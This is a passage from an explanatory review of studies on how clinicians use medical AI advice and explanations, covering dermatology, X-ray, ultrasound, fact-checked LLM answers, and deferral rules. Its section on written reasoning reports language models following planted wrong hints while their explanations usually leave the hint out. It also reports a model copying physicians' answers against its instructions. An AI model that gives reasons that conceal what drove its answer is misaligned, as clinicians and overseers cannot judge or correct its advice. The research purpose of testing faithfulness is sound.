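Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor text than from poor heat maps or poor similar images, which suggests that they were responding to the text's fluency. The text seldom contained invented details. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that harmless moles can also show. A reader could have checked this reason against the picture, found it accurate and still ended up with the wrong diagnosis.

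### Physicians and the plain prediction

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and could give up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The researchers had selected the images so that the AI would be right on about 79% of them. In the model's own tests, its accuracy averaged 48% across the four main diseases, so physicians using it in practice would have seen far more wrong advice.

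AI improved their accuracy with every display. These are the adjusted gains in percentage points:

| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the plain prediction and least with text explanations. The 8.1-point difference between the two could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. When all three diagnoses were counted, physicians improved most with the heat map.

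Zewe's MIT News article on the experiment, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but doesn't mention that the difference was not significant. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) does mention this, and its figures for the published version, 17.7 and 25.8, match the preprint's. The experiment found no sign that text made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone, but it didn't establish that text made them less accurate.

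Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they had. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' training, which let them test an explanation against what they already knew. That is plausible, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had much less room to fall than that of lay people, who were right about 70% of the time. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has also followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same.

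Text appeared to have one benefit for physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, a statistically significant difference. This would be useful in a clinic because doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong know when to ask a colleague, though it isn't calibration in the strict sense. The finding rests on at most about 40 physicians, so it needs to be replicated.

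### Boxes on chest X-rays and a random confidence score

Confidence scores get less attention than explanations in these experiments. One exception is a 2022 experiment run from Johns Hopkins University, in which 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

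Part of the experiment compared two types of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious region, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Expert radiologists prepared both, so the explanations were probably better than most software would produce.

| | Box around the region | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
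| Final diagnosis right when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes gave better results than examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and not significant. The gap between the first two rows is more alarming. Each X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, and their combined accuracy was 89% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. No group read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of that gap arose because good advice helped and how much because bad advice harmed. It also can't show whether either explanation was better than none.

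The researchers also combined speed and agreement into one measure, which was high when a physician quickly adopted the AI's answer. Boxes raised this measure whether the advice was right or wrong. A box can legitimately save time by showing physicians where to look, but their quick agreement with wrong answers suggests that they were using the box as a reason to stop looking.

The physicians didn't seem to notice that the display changed their accuracy by more than seven points. Neither the type of explanation nor the stated confidence significantly affected how useful they rated the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnosis, so asking clinicians which display they prefer would have missed the effect.

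The stated confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right, so physicians would have done best to ignore it. Physicians outside radiology benefited more from boxes than from examples only when the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The boxes were also drawn more tightly when the confidence was high, so the number may not have caused these differences.

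Random confidence scores are a poor test of how much real ones could help. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor alone is right in 75. The AI states 90% confidence in 60 cases and 65% in the other 40, and is right at those rates. A doctor who follows the AI in the first group and decides alone in the second can expect 54 + 30 = 84 right answers, more than either would get separately. If the confidence scores were random, the same policy would give 48 + 30 = 78, fewer than the 80 from following the AI every time.

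This assumes that the doctor is equally accurate in both groups. If the AI's uncertain cases are also the ones doctors find hard, the benefit shrinks. Xu and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical displays with and without the confidence score, so their results for the plain prediction don't establish that the score helped either.

### Explanations of a biased model

The wrong advice in the X-ray experiment was scattered among the cases. Real models can also be wrong in a consistent way, for example by overdiagnosing a disease in one group of patients. An explanation should help with such errors by showing that the model is relying on the wrong information.

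Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians evaluate AI advice in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis.

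Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heat maps explained the predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps gave clinicians the evidence they needed to distrust the biased model, but on the whole they didn't use it. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them.

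Clinicians have difficulty spotting such a bias partly because they see one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell whether an odd heat map for an 82-year-old is a quirk or part of a pattern across many older patients. A hospital can find the bias by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for older patients, without asking clinicians to recognise it from heat maps.

### Ten readers and a definition of appropriate reliance

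Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, looked more closely at individual differences. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images of its head, which they would normally measure. Each went through 65 images three times, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the new one.

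| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimate helped the readers considerably. Adding explanations brought a further improvement, but it was not statistically significant and might have come from practice, because everyone did the stages in the same order. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the readers would have done better by accepting its estimates than by adjusting them.

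Fetal age estimates vary in accuracy rather than being simply right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues defined appropriate reliance by comparing the model's estimate for each image with the reader's first estimate. Reliance was appropriate if the reader moved closer to the model's estimate when it was the more accurate of the two, or did not move closer when it wasn't. The examples below are for a fetus whose true age is 30 weeks.

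| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 29 weeks | 28 weeks | Appropriate: the reader moved towards a better estimate |
| 26 weeks | 29 weeks | 26 weeks | Under-reliance |
| 29 weeks | 25 weeks | 29 weeks | Appropriate: the reader ignored a worse estimate |
| 29 weeks | 25 weeks | 27 weeks | Over-reliance |

By this measure, readers relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

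The definition scores the decision whether to move towards the model's estimate, not the accuracy of the final estimate. This is sensible, because a reader can't know the truth in advance. But it ignores how far the reader moves, so going from 26 weeks to 27 counts as much as going from 26 to 29. It also gives high scores to readers who follow a good model without judgment. A reader who always moved towards this model's estimate would have scored the share of images on which the model was better, which was probably large. Readers' scores should therefore be compared with the score from always following the model.

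Individual readers differed widely from these averages. With explanations, six improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One reader's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98% after seeing explanations, and that reader improved by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% agreement to 69%, got 4.4 days worse, and reported that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third agreed with every estimate in both stages and wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be explanation enough, which is the extrinsic kind of trust that TREWS users described.

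The readers' trust in the model did not rise significantly and may have fallen, although explanations are often supposed to increase trust. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the whole study. Some found the highlighted regions confusing or irrelevant. Losing trust might be reasonable if the explanations showed accurately how the model worked, but here it led some readers to reject estimates that were better than their own.

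### Better results with explanations

The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using an AI that gave only its prediction and one that also explained it. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant difference of 2.8 points.

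This study may have had a better result because its readers were specialists in the task, unlike Xu's primary care physicians or the sonographers. It may also have helped that the explanations were designed to resemble dermatologists' own, so readers could compare them with what they would normally look for. Even so, 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same. As with the lay people, the average could have risen because the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes or only because they followed its good advice more often.

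*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI, compared with a prediction alone. Xu and colleagues point out that the study found no significant difference in accuracy. More trust without more accuracy is an improvement only if the dermatologists had trusted the AI too little.

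AICare, a system in use at hospitals in China, predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis and the risk of premature birth in pregnancies with twins or more. Clinicians can follow the risk over time, see which test results contributed most, and click on any result to see its history. An LLM also writes a summary.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, asked 16 clinicians to assess five patients with AICare and five from ordinary records. The researchers deliberately included cases the model got wrong. Clinicians found the work less demanding with AICare and were more confident in their answers, but their accuracy was about the same.

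Dialysis records can run to dozens of test results over many visits, so a lower workload is a benefit if accuracy doesn't suffer. The higher confidence is more worrying, because the clinicians weren't noticeably more accurate. With only 80 assessments in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in accuracy in either direction. The comparison was with no AI at all, so the benefits may come mostly from the predictions or the charts rather than the explanations.

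### Whether expertise protects clinicians

Xu told Columbia DBMI that explanations affect people differently because an expert can weigh an explanation against existing knowledge, but for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". If he is right, less experienced people, who most need help from AI, are also the easiest to mislead.

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't establish this. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A participant counted as "deferential" if the AI had also correctly answered every question that participant got right. After adjustment, the proportion of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students.

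That supports the theory, but the measure is poor for a task this hard. Each physician saw only two or three images with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get all of them wrong about three-quarters of the time, and would then count as deferential. More skilled physicians are less likely to be labelled deferential, whatever their attitude to the AI. Deferential participants were also less accurate before they saw any advice, but the definition makes some such link inevitable.

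In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated correct advice as much more useful than wrong advice. The difference was smaller among the other physicians, which suggests that radiologists were better at recognising bad advice.

In the AICare study, senior clinicians clicked through more of the underlying data than junior clinicians to challenge the system's conclusions, and took slightly longer over each case. Junior clinicians used the display to organise their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues regard both approaches as valuable, but a junior clinician who organises an analysis around the AI's list of risk factors may overlook whatever the list omits. The study had too few participants to show whether that happened.

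Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which of the ten ultrasound readers would benefit from explanations. However, the readers who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved. Ten people are too few to rule out an effect of experience, but a hospital shouldn't assume it can tell from job titles who needs protection from bad advice.

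The people who act on a patient ranking are often non-specialists, such as triage nurses, clinical officers or junior doctors on night shifts. An explanation that consultants find easy to judge could affect these staff differently, so they should be the ones who test it.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Half the participants recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The rest saw the advice together with the image. To keep the effort equal, they also answered twice, with the advice hidden the second time.

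The expected problem is what psychologists call anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. A physician who sees "Lyme disease" beside a rash may look only for signs of Lyme disease. If the physician has already written down another diagnosis, they can compare the suggestion with it.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. It seemed to affect deference more. When the advice came first, the share of lay people who counted as deferential was about eight percentage points higher on average, though this wasn't significant after adjustment. Among physicians who got text, the share was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI describes the clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first. But the physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with roughly 19 in each,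 so 19 points is about four people. The measure of deference also has the weakness already described.

However, the order limits what the main physician result can support. The physicians who appeared to resist wrong advice had committed to a diagnosis before seeing it, which most clinical software doesn't require. TriageGO shows its suggested level before the nurse records one, and a sepsis alert displays its conclusion immediately. Resistance measured in the safer order may not carry over to these systems.

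Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice. The evidence for this is suggestive, and the amount of added work depends on the task. A radiologist reading a mammogram forms an opinion anyway, so hiding the AI's marks until then, as MASAI did, adds little work. A triage nurse could enter a level before TriageGO shows its own. This would take a few seconds and give the hospital the before-and-after record it needs to measure reliance. But a clinical officer who sees six patients an hour might resent answering every question twice.

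A ranked list creates a further difficulty because its order reveals which cases the AI rated most urgent, even if the scores and reasons are hidden. The software can still withhold the suspected disease and its location until the doctor has looked at the case. When an alert concerns a patient who may deteriorate within the hour, even that delay could be too long, and the clinician will have to judge the advice with the AI's answer already in view.

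## Whether the written reasoning of language models can be checked and believed

Clinicians who see the AI's answer before forming their own can at least examine the reasons that come with it. Large language models write those reasons in sentences, and a clinician may want to know whether the patient's record and the guidelines support them, and whether the model used them to reach its answer.

A model can give a reason that is checkable but not faithful, meaning that it isn't what led the model to its choice. For example, a model might recommend a drug because the referral letter mentioned it, but justify the choice by correctly citing a guideline that lists the drug. Grading the text for correctness therefore can't measure faithfulness, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out.

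### Splitting an answer into claims

Atomic fact-checking is a way to make written reasons easier to verify. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can check by itself, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system for cancer treatment that works in five steps:

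1. The software finds the guideline passages that best match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them.
2. The model splits the answer into single claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the software finds fresh passages, and the model labels the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

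The software can link each claim to a guideline passage. Guidelines don't contain facts about the individual patient, so the model checks those facts against the question.

Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran a randomised trial of this kind of display. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each, for AI recommendations on cancer treatment. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% when the recommendation came as separate claims linked to guidelines. The researchers also report the effect as Cohen's d:

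d = (average rating with the display − average rating without it) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The new display had an effect size of 0.94 on clinicians' trust in the advice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average clinician with the display trusted the advice more than about 83% of those without it. Traditional ways of explaining the advice had smaller effects, from 0.25 to 0.50.

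This is a large effect on clinicians' trust, but the abstract reports no effect on their decisions. It also doesn't state whether the trial included wrong recommendations, which are needed to test whether trust is appropriate. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and the display raises trust equally in right and wrong ones. Clinicians would trust about 60 of the right ones instead of 24, but also about seven of the wrong ones instead of three. Six of the trial's eleven researchers also worked on the fact-checking method.

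### What a "true" label is worth

How far the display can be trusted depends on how accurate the checker is. Vladika and colleagues tested the checker on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. When it labelled a claim false, it was right 85% of the time. But it caught only 46% of the wrong claims and left the rest labelled "true". It caught 25% of the hallucinations (statements that contradict established knowledge), though there were only a handful of these. The 80% detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from another model, on simpler questions that the team had used to tune the system.

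The checking was still worthwhile, because it improved half of the tumour board answers and made 7.5% worse. However, the links are less reliable than they look. In a separate test, the best linking method put the correct passage first for 75% of claims and among the top three for 92%. With that method, a doctor who opened only the first link would miss the correct passage for about a quarter of claims.

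Errors that get past an automatic checker can be very small. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims about heart disease that a checker had accepted and found five errors. One claim gave a threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline gives 170. Another listed a class IIa recommendation as class I, the strongest class. A doctor would need to read the linked passage carefully, rather than rely on the checker's tick, to notice these errors. A second automatic checker helped to find them. Of the accepted claims it disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of a random sample, so human checking would be most useful for disputed claims.

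Checking claims one by one also can't show what an answer leaves out. An answer could make seven true claims in favour of a drug but omit that the patient's kidneys are failing, which makes the drug unsuitable. And at 15 seconds each, checking seven claims would take nearly two minutes, about as long as many triage nurses have for the whole patient.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

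In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with an AI that is sometimes wrong. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites sources for its answers. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

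Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

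When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues rightly call this a key safety risk, but switching was generally reasonable, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column. Physicians gained 93 right answers by switching and lost 15. The same figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its every answer.

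The supportive source may not have caused the switching, because physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more kindly, and nobody saw the answers without citations. Still, the result shows why a link to a source is not a safeguard by itself. Readers treat the link as evidence for the answer, and on average it is good evidence, but it does not protect them when a real passage appears to support a wrong answer.

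A small comparison in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) is another reason for caution about asking clinicians which reasons they prefer. VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, writes reasons that a reader can trace to the patient's chart. Clinician reviewers compared its reasons with those of another system for 16 matches, without knowing which system had written which. They rated VERDICT's reasons more useful for 13 matches and the two systems' reasons equally useful for the other three. But the researchers had chosen the matches so that VERDICT's decision was wrong in eight of them. The reviewers must therefore have preferred its reasons in at least five cases where its decision was wrong.

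Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice.

### An AI that criticises the doctor's diagnosis

A model's written reasoning can also respond to the doctor's reasoning. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to act as a collaborator. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

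The researchers randomised sessions to one of two orders. In the first, the physician pasted the case into the system, read the AI's analysis and then answered. In the second, the physician answered using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site, pasted in the case along with those answers, and then kept or revised them. The system could produce a table that listed each diagnosis, who had suggested it, and the findings for and against it. Physicians could then ask the AI about any of this.

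Two physicians who didn't know the source of each answer marked it out of 19.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to the median.)

The 75% is the average for the first answers that physicians in the second-opinion group gave before they saw the AI, not the result of a separate control group. The rise to 82% compares the same people before and after, so some of it could come from looking at the case twice. The randomised comparison is between seeing the AI first and seeing it as a second opinion. The overall difference of three points could be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter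 most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the dermatology experiment's advice that clinicians should decide before they see the AI's answer. The AI in this trial scored higher than the physicians, and the researchers had planted no wrong advice, so any order that made physicians follow the AI more closely would raise their scores. Even so, when the AI's answer came second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so its advice did some harm.

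In one favorable example of checkable reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case didn't mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F, and GPT-4 accepted the correction. The physician could check the claim against the patient's temperature without knowing how GPT-4 works.

A less visible flaw of the second-opinion order was that the AI partly copied the physician's answers, although its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases in which the AI had received those answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48%, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician who gets the same three diagnoses back, with new evidence for each, could easily conclude that two independent assessments agree. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software obtain the AI's assessment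 before giving it the physician's.

### Testing reasons with a hint

The physician's answer in that trial worked like a hint, and researchers use deliberate hints to test whether written reasoning is faithful. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, since nothing else has changed. The researchers then check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint. If it argues only from the patient's symptoms, it has left out the cause of the answer.

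Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint stated an answer directly, for example "The correct answer is option B". The table shows the results when the hint gave a wrong option.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
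| Right answers with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the hinted wrong option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

All three models could answer most of the questions, but all three usually abandoned the right answer when a hint pointed to a wrong one. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations hardly ever mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half the time, which would let an alert reader discount the answer. But Claude followed wrong hints slightly more often than ChatGPT did, so a model that discloses hints more often does not necessarily resist them better.

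The hint was more like an instruction than anything in a normal patient record, so these rates probably overstate how easily a stray remark would sway the models. A subtler cue had almost no effect, as the models did not start favouring B when the worked examples in the prompt always had the right answer in position B. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tested reasoning models on medical questions with seven kinds of hint. No model combined high accuracy with resistance to misleading hints and openness about them. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on whichever version it uses.

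One objection to the test is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title states this. A hint towards option B might lead a model to look harder at B and find an argument that then decides its answer. The written argument would be part of the cause of the answer, even though it left out the hint. This is a fair point about degrees of faithfulness, and the test can't rule out such cases. It is less reassuring for a doctor, who would judge the argument differently on learning that the model had been told the answer first.

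### Removing evidence and rewriting the question

Other tests start from the stated reasons. Afolabi and colleagues required the models to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. They then masked one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Masking changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

The other 90% may still have contributed to the answers, because an exam question often contains several clues to one disease, and a careful doctor who lost one of them would give the same diagnosis. The stars in TREWS have the same weakness when two measurements carry the same information. Afolabi and colleagues put more weight on their finding that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. But they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and the first share is based on only eight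 to 14 questions per model. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the facts in medical questions put to language models. They swapped the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or replaced a word such as "mild" with its opposite. In one example, a model answered correctly that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness, the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness and its answer stayed the same.

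In 11 models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The unchanged answers were usually not mistakes, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. Reasoning that doesn't reflect the new fact is more worrying, but a good explanation needn't mention the patient's sex if the disease affects men and women alike, so 72.9% probably overstates the problem.

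The same team altered the models' reasoning and let them continue from the changed text. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models did just as well when they gave no reasoning at all, so the written steps contributed little to accuracy on these questions. However, most of the 11 models were small, and exam questions favor recall. Written steps are more likely to matter when a model has to combine findings from a long record. Hospitals shouldn't assume that findings from exam questions, whether for or against the value of written reasoning, will hold for patient records.

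### A true argument without the deciding factor

A made-up case shows what such a failure could look like on a triage list. A 58-year-old woman with diabetes comes to an emergency department with an hour of burning discomfort behind her breastbone. It began after lunch and eased a little when she took an antacid. She is sweating, and her first ECG is normal. The receptionist has typed "probably reflux again" in the notes.

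A language model ranks her as routine and gives these reasons:

- The pain is burning and began after a meal.
- An antacid gave some relief.
- The ECG shows no sign of a heart attack.

All three statements are true, and a doctor can check them against the record in under a minute. A fact-checker that tests each claim separately would also pass them. Together they read like a sensible case for acid reflux.

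Someone then deletes the receptionist's three-word remark and runs the model again. It ranks the patient as urgent, citing her diabetes, age and sweating, and noting that one normal ECG doesn't exclude a heart attack. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so one reversal is weak evidence. But if the model ranks her as urgent in 18 of 20 runs without the remark and 3 of 20 with it, the remark determined her place in the queue, even though the first explanation didn't mention it.

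The explanation also omitted the evidence against its conclusion. A doctor who checked only the listed reasons would miss both this evidence and the receptionist's influence. Reading the whole record would reveal the sweating and the diabetes, and the doctor might then raise the patient's priority without learning about the receptionist's influence. Checking the claims therefore wasn't enough to protect this patient, but the explanation didn't strictly need to be faithful either. If it had been required to list the strongest evidence against its conclusion, the doctor would have had the missing information.

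### When an unfaithful argument is good enough

Some people would reply that a doctor doesn't need to know where an argument came from. If a colleague guesses anaemia from long experience and then points to a low haemoglobin and small red cells, those results support the diagnosis whether or not they prompted the guess. The alert about the anaemic two-year-old in Kenya was useful in the same way, however GPT-4o arrived at a red alert.

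This reply is convincing where the stated facts are enough to establish the conclusion. For example, confirming the facts is enough to confirm a warning about a drug interaction, a missed abnormal result or a dose above the guideline's maximum. The reply is much weaker where the doctor has to weigh evidence, because true facts can then support opposite conclusions, as with the woman with chest discomfort and the harmless but asymmetrical mole that GPT-4V explained as melanoma. The argument also assumes that the reader has the time and knowledge to find the gaps, which a junior doctor on a night shift may lack.

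Even if clinicians can check a model's argument, they can't use it to predict how the model will treat the next patient unless the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can sometimes guarantee this for simpler models. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, compute the smallest set of a patient's features that forces a model's answer, whatever the other features are. Their method can show that a model reaches the right diagnosis without needing the symptom that doctors regard as decisive. A language model's written reasoning has no such guarantee, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that had compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal workings.

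Ranking makes the difference more important, because clinicians mostly read the reasons for patients near the top of a list. If a hidden influence moves a patient up, a doctor soon examines them and finds the mistake. If it moves a patient down, nobody may read the explanation. Clinicians can check individual claims as they work, but only the hospital can look for hidden influences across many patients. It could take a few hundred past cases and add a receptionist's or referrer's guess to half of them at random. It could then measure how far those patients move down the list and check whether the written reasons mention the guess. If patients move and the reasons never mention the guess, the hospital can stop sending such guesses to the model.

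## Rules for handing a case to a human when the AI is unsure

A hospital can't have someone check every answer an AI system gives, even when the answers come with written reasons, so it needs a rule for choosing which cases go to a person. Most of these rules weigh the harm from one kind of mistake against the harm from another, and they work only as well as the probabilities they use.

### How high a risk should trigger an alert

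Suppose a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. If the software alerts a doctor, there is a 1 − p chance that the alert is a false alarm, which costs C_FP. If it doesn't, there is a chance p of missing a deterioration, which costs C_FN. The expected costs are:

cost of alerting = (1 − p) × C_FP

cost of not alerting = p × C_FN

Alerting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to:

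alert when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so the hospital doesn't have to put a price on a life. But it does have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. (The prompt for AI Consult in Kenya makes the same choice in words, without stating a ratio.)

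The formula assumes that p is the true risk. In the made-up example below, the threshold is 10%, and the model estimates twice the true risk for surgical patients and half the true risk for medical patients. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

| | True risk | Stated risk | What happens | Expected cost | Expected cost of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patient | 6% | 12% | Alert | 0.94 | 0.54 |
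| Medical patient | 15% | 7.5% | No alert | 1.35 | 0.85 |

The doctor goes to the surgical patient, who needed the visit less. No single threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to include the medical patient also includes the surgical one. If the model had instead doubled everyone's risk estimate, the hospital could have raised the threshold to 20% and got every decision right.

### Comparing the AI's errors with the human's

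An alert threshold depends on how ill the patient might be. A deferral rule depends on who is more likely to get the case right:

defer when (AI's chance of error − human's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the human's time

Suppose preventing one error is worth 50 human reviews. Handing a case to a human is then worthwhile if the human's chance of error is more than two percentage points lower than the AI's. On a blurred X-ray, the AI might have a 40% chance of error and the radiologist 39%. The AI is very unsure, but the one-point difference is too small to justify a review, and a new X-ray would help more. On a clearer image where the AI has a 6% chance of error and the radiologist 1%, a review is worthwhile even though the AI is fairly confident.

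*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study of legal cases, gives a simpler rule that treats the human as always right. The AI decides alone when its confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error), a threshold of 98% with the costs above. However, this rule sends people many cases on which they do no better than the software.

### How CoDoC learned when to defer

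We can estimate how likely a radiologist is to misread a particular image from how often radiologists misread past images with similar AI scores. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google or its DeepMind laboratory, used this idea to build CoDoC, which they described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; published in Nature Medicine in 2023). Other researchers had searched for deferral thresholds on German mammograms, but the CoDoC team tested the approach on two diseases, in three countries and with several AI products.

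CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It never uses the image. It also leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, which helps because regulators often require such software to stay fixed. The made-up figures below show the principle for an AI that calls a mammogram suspicious when its score is above 0.5.

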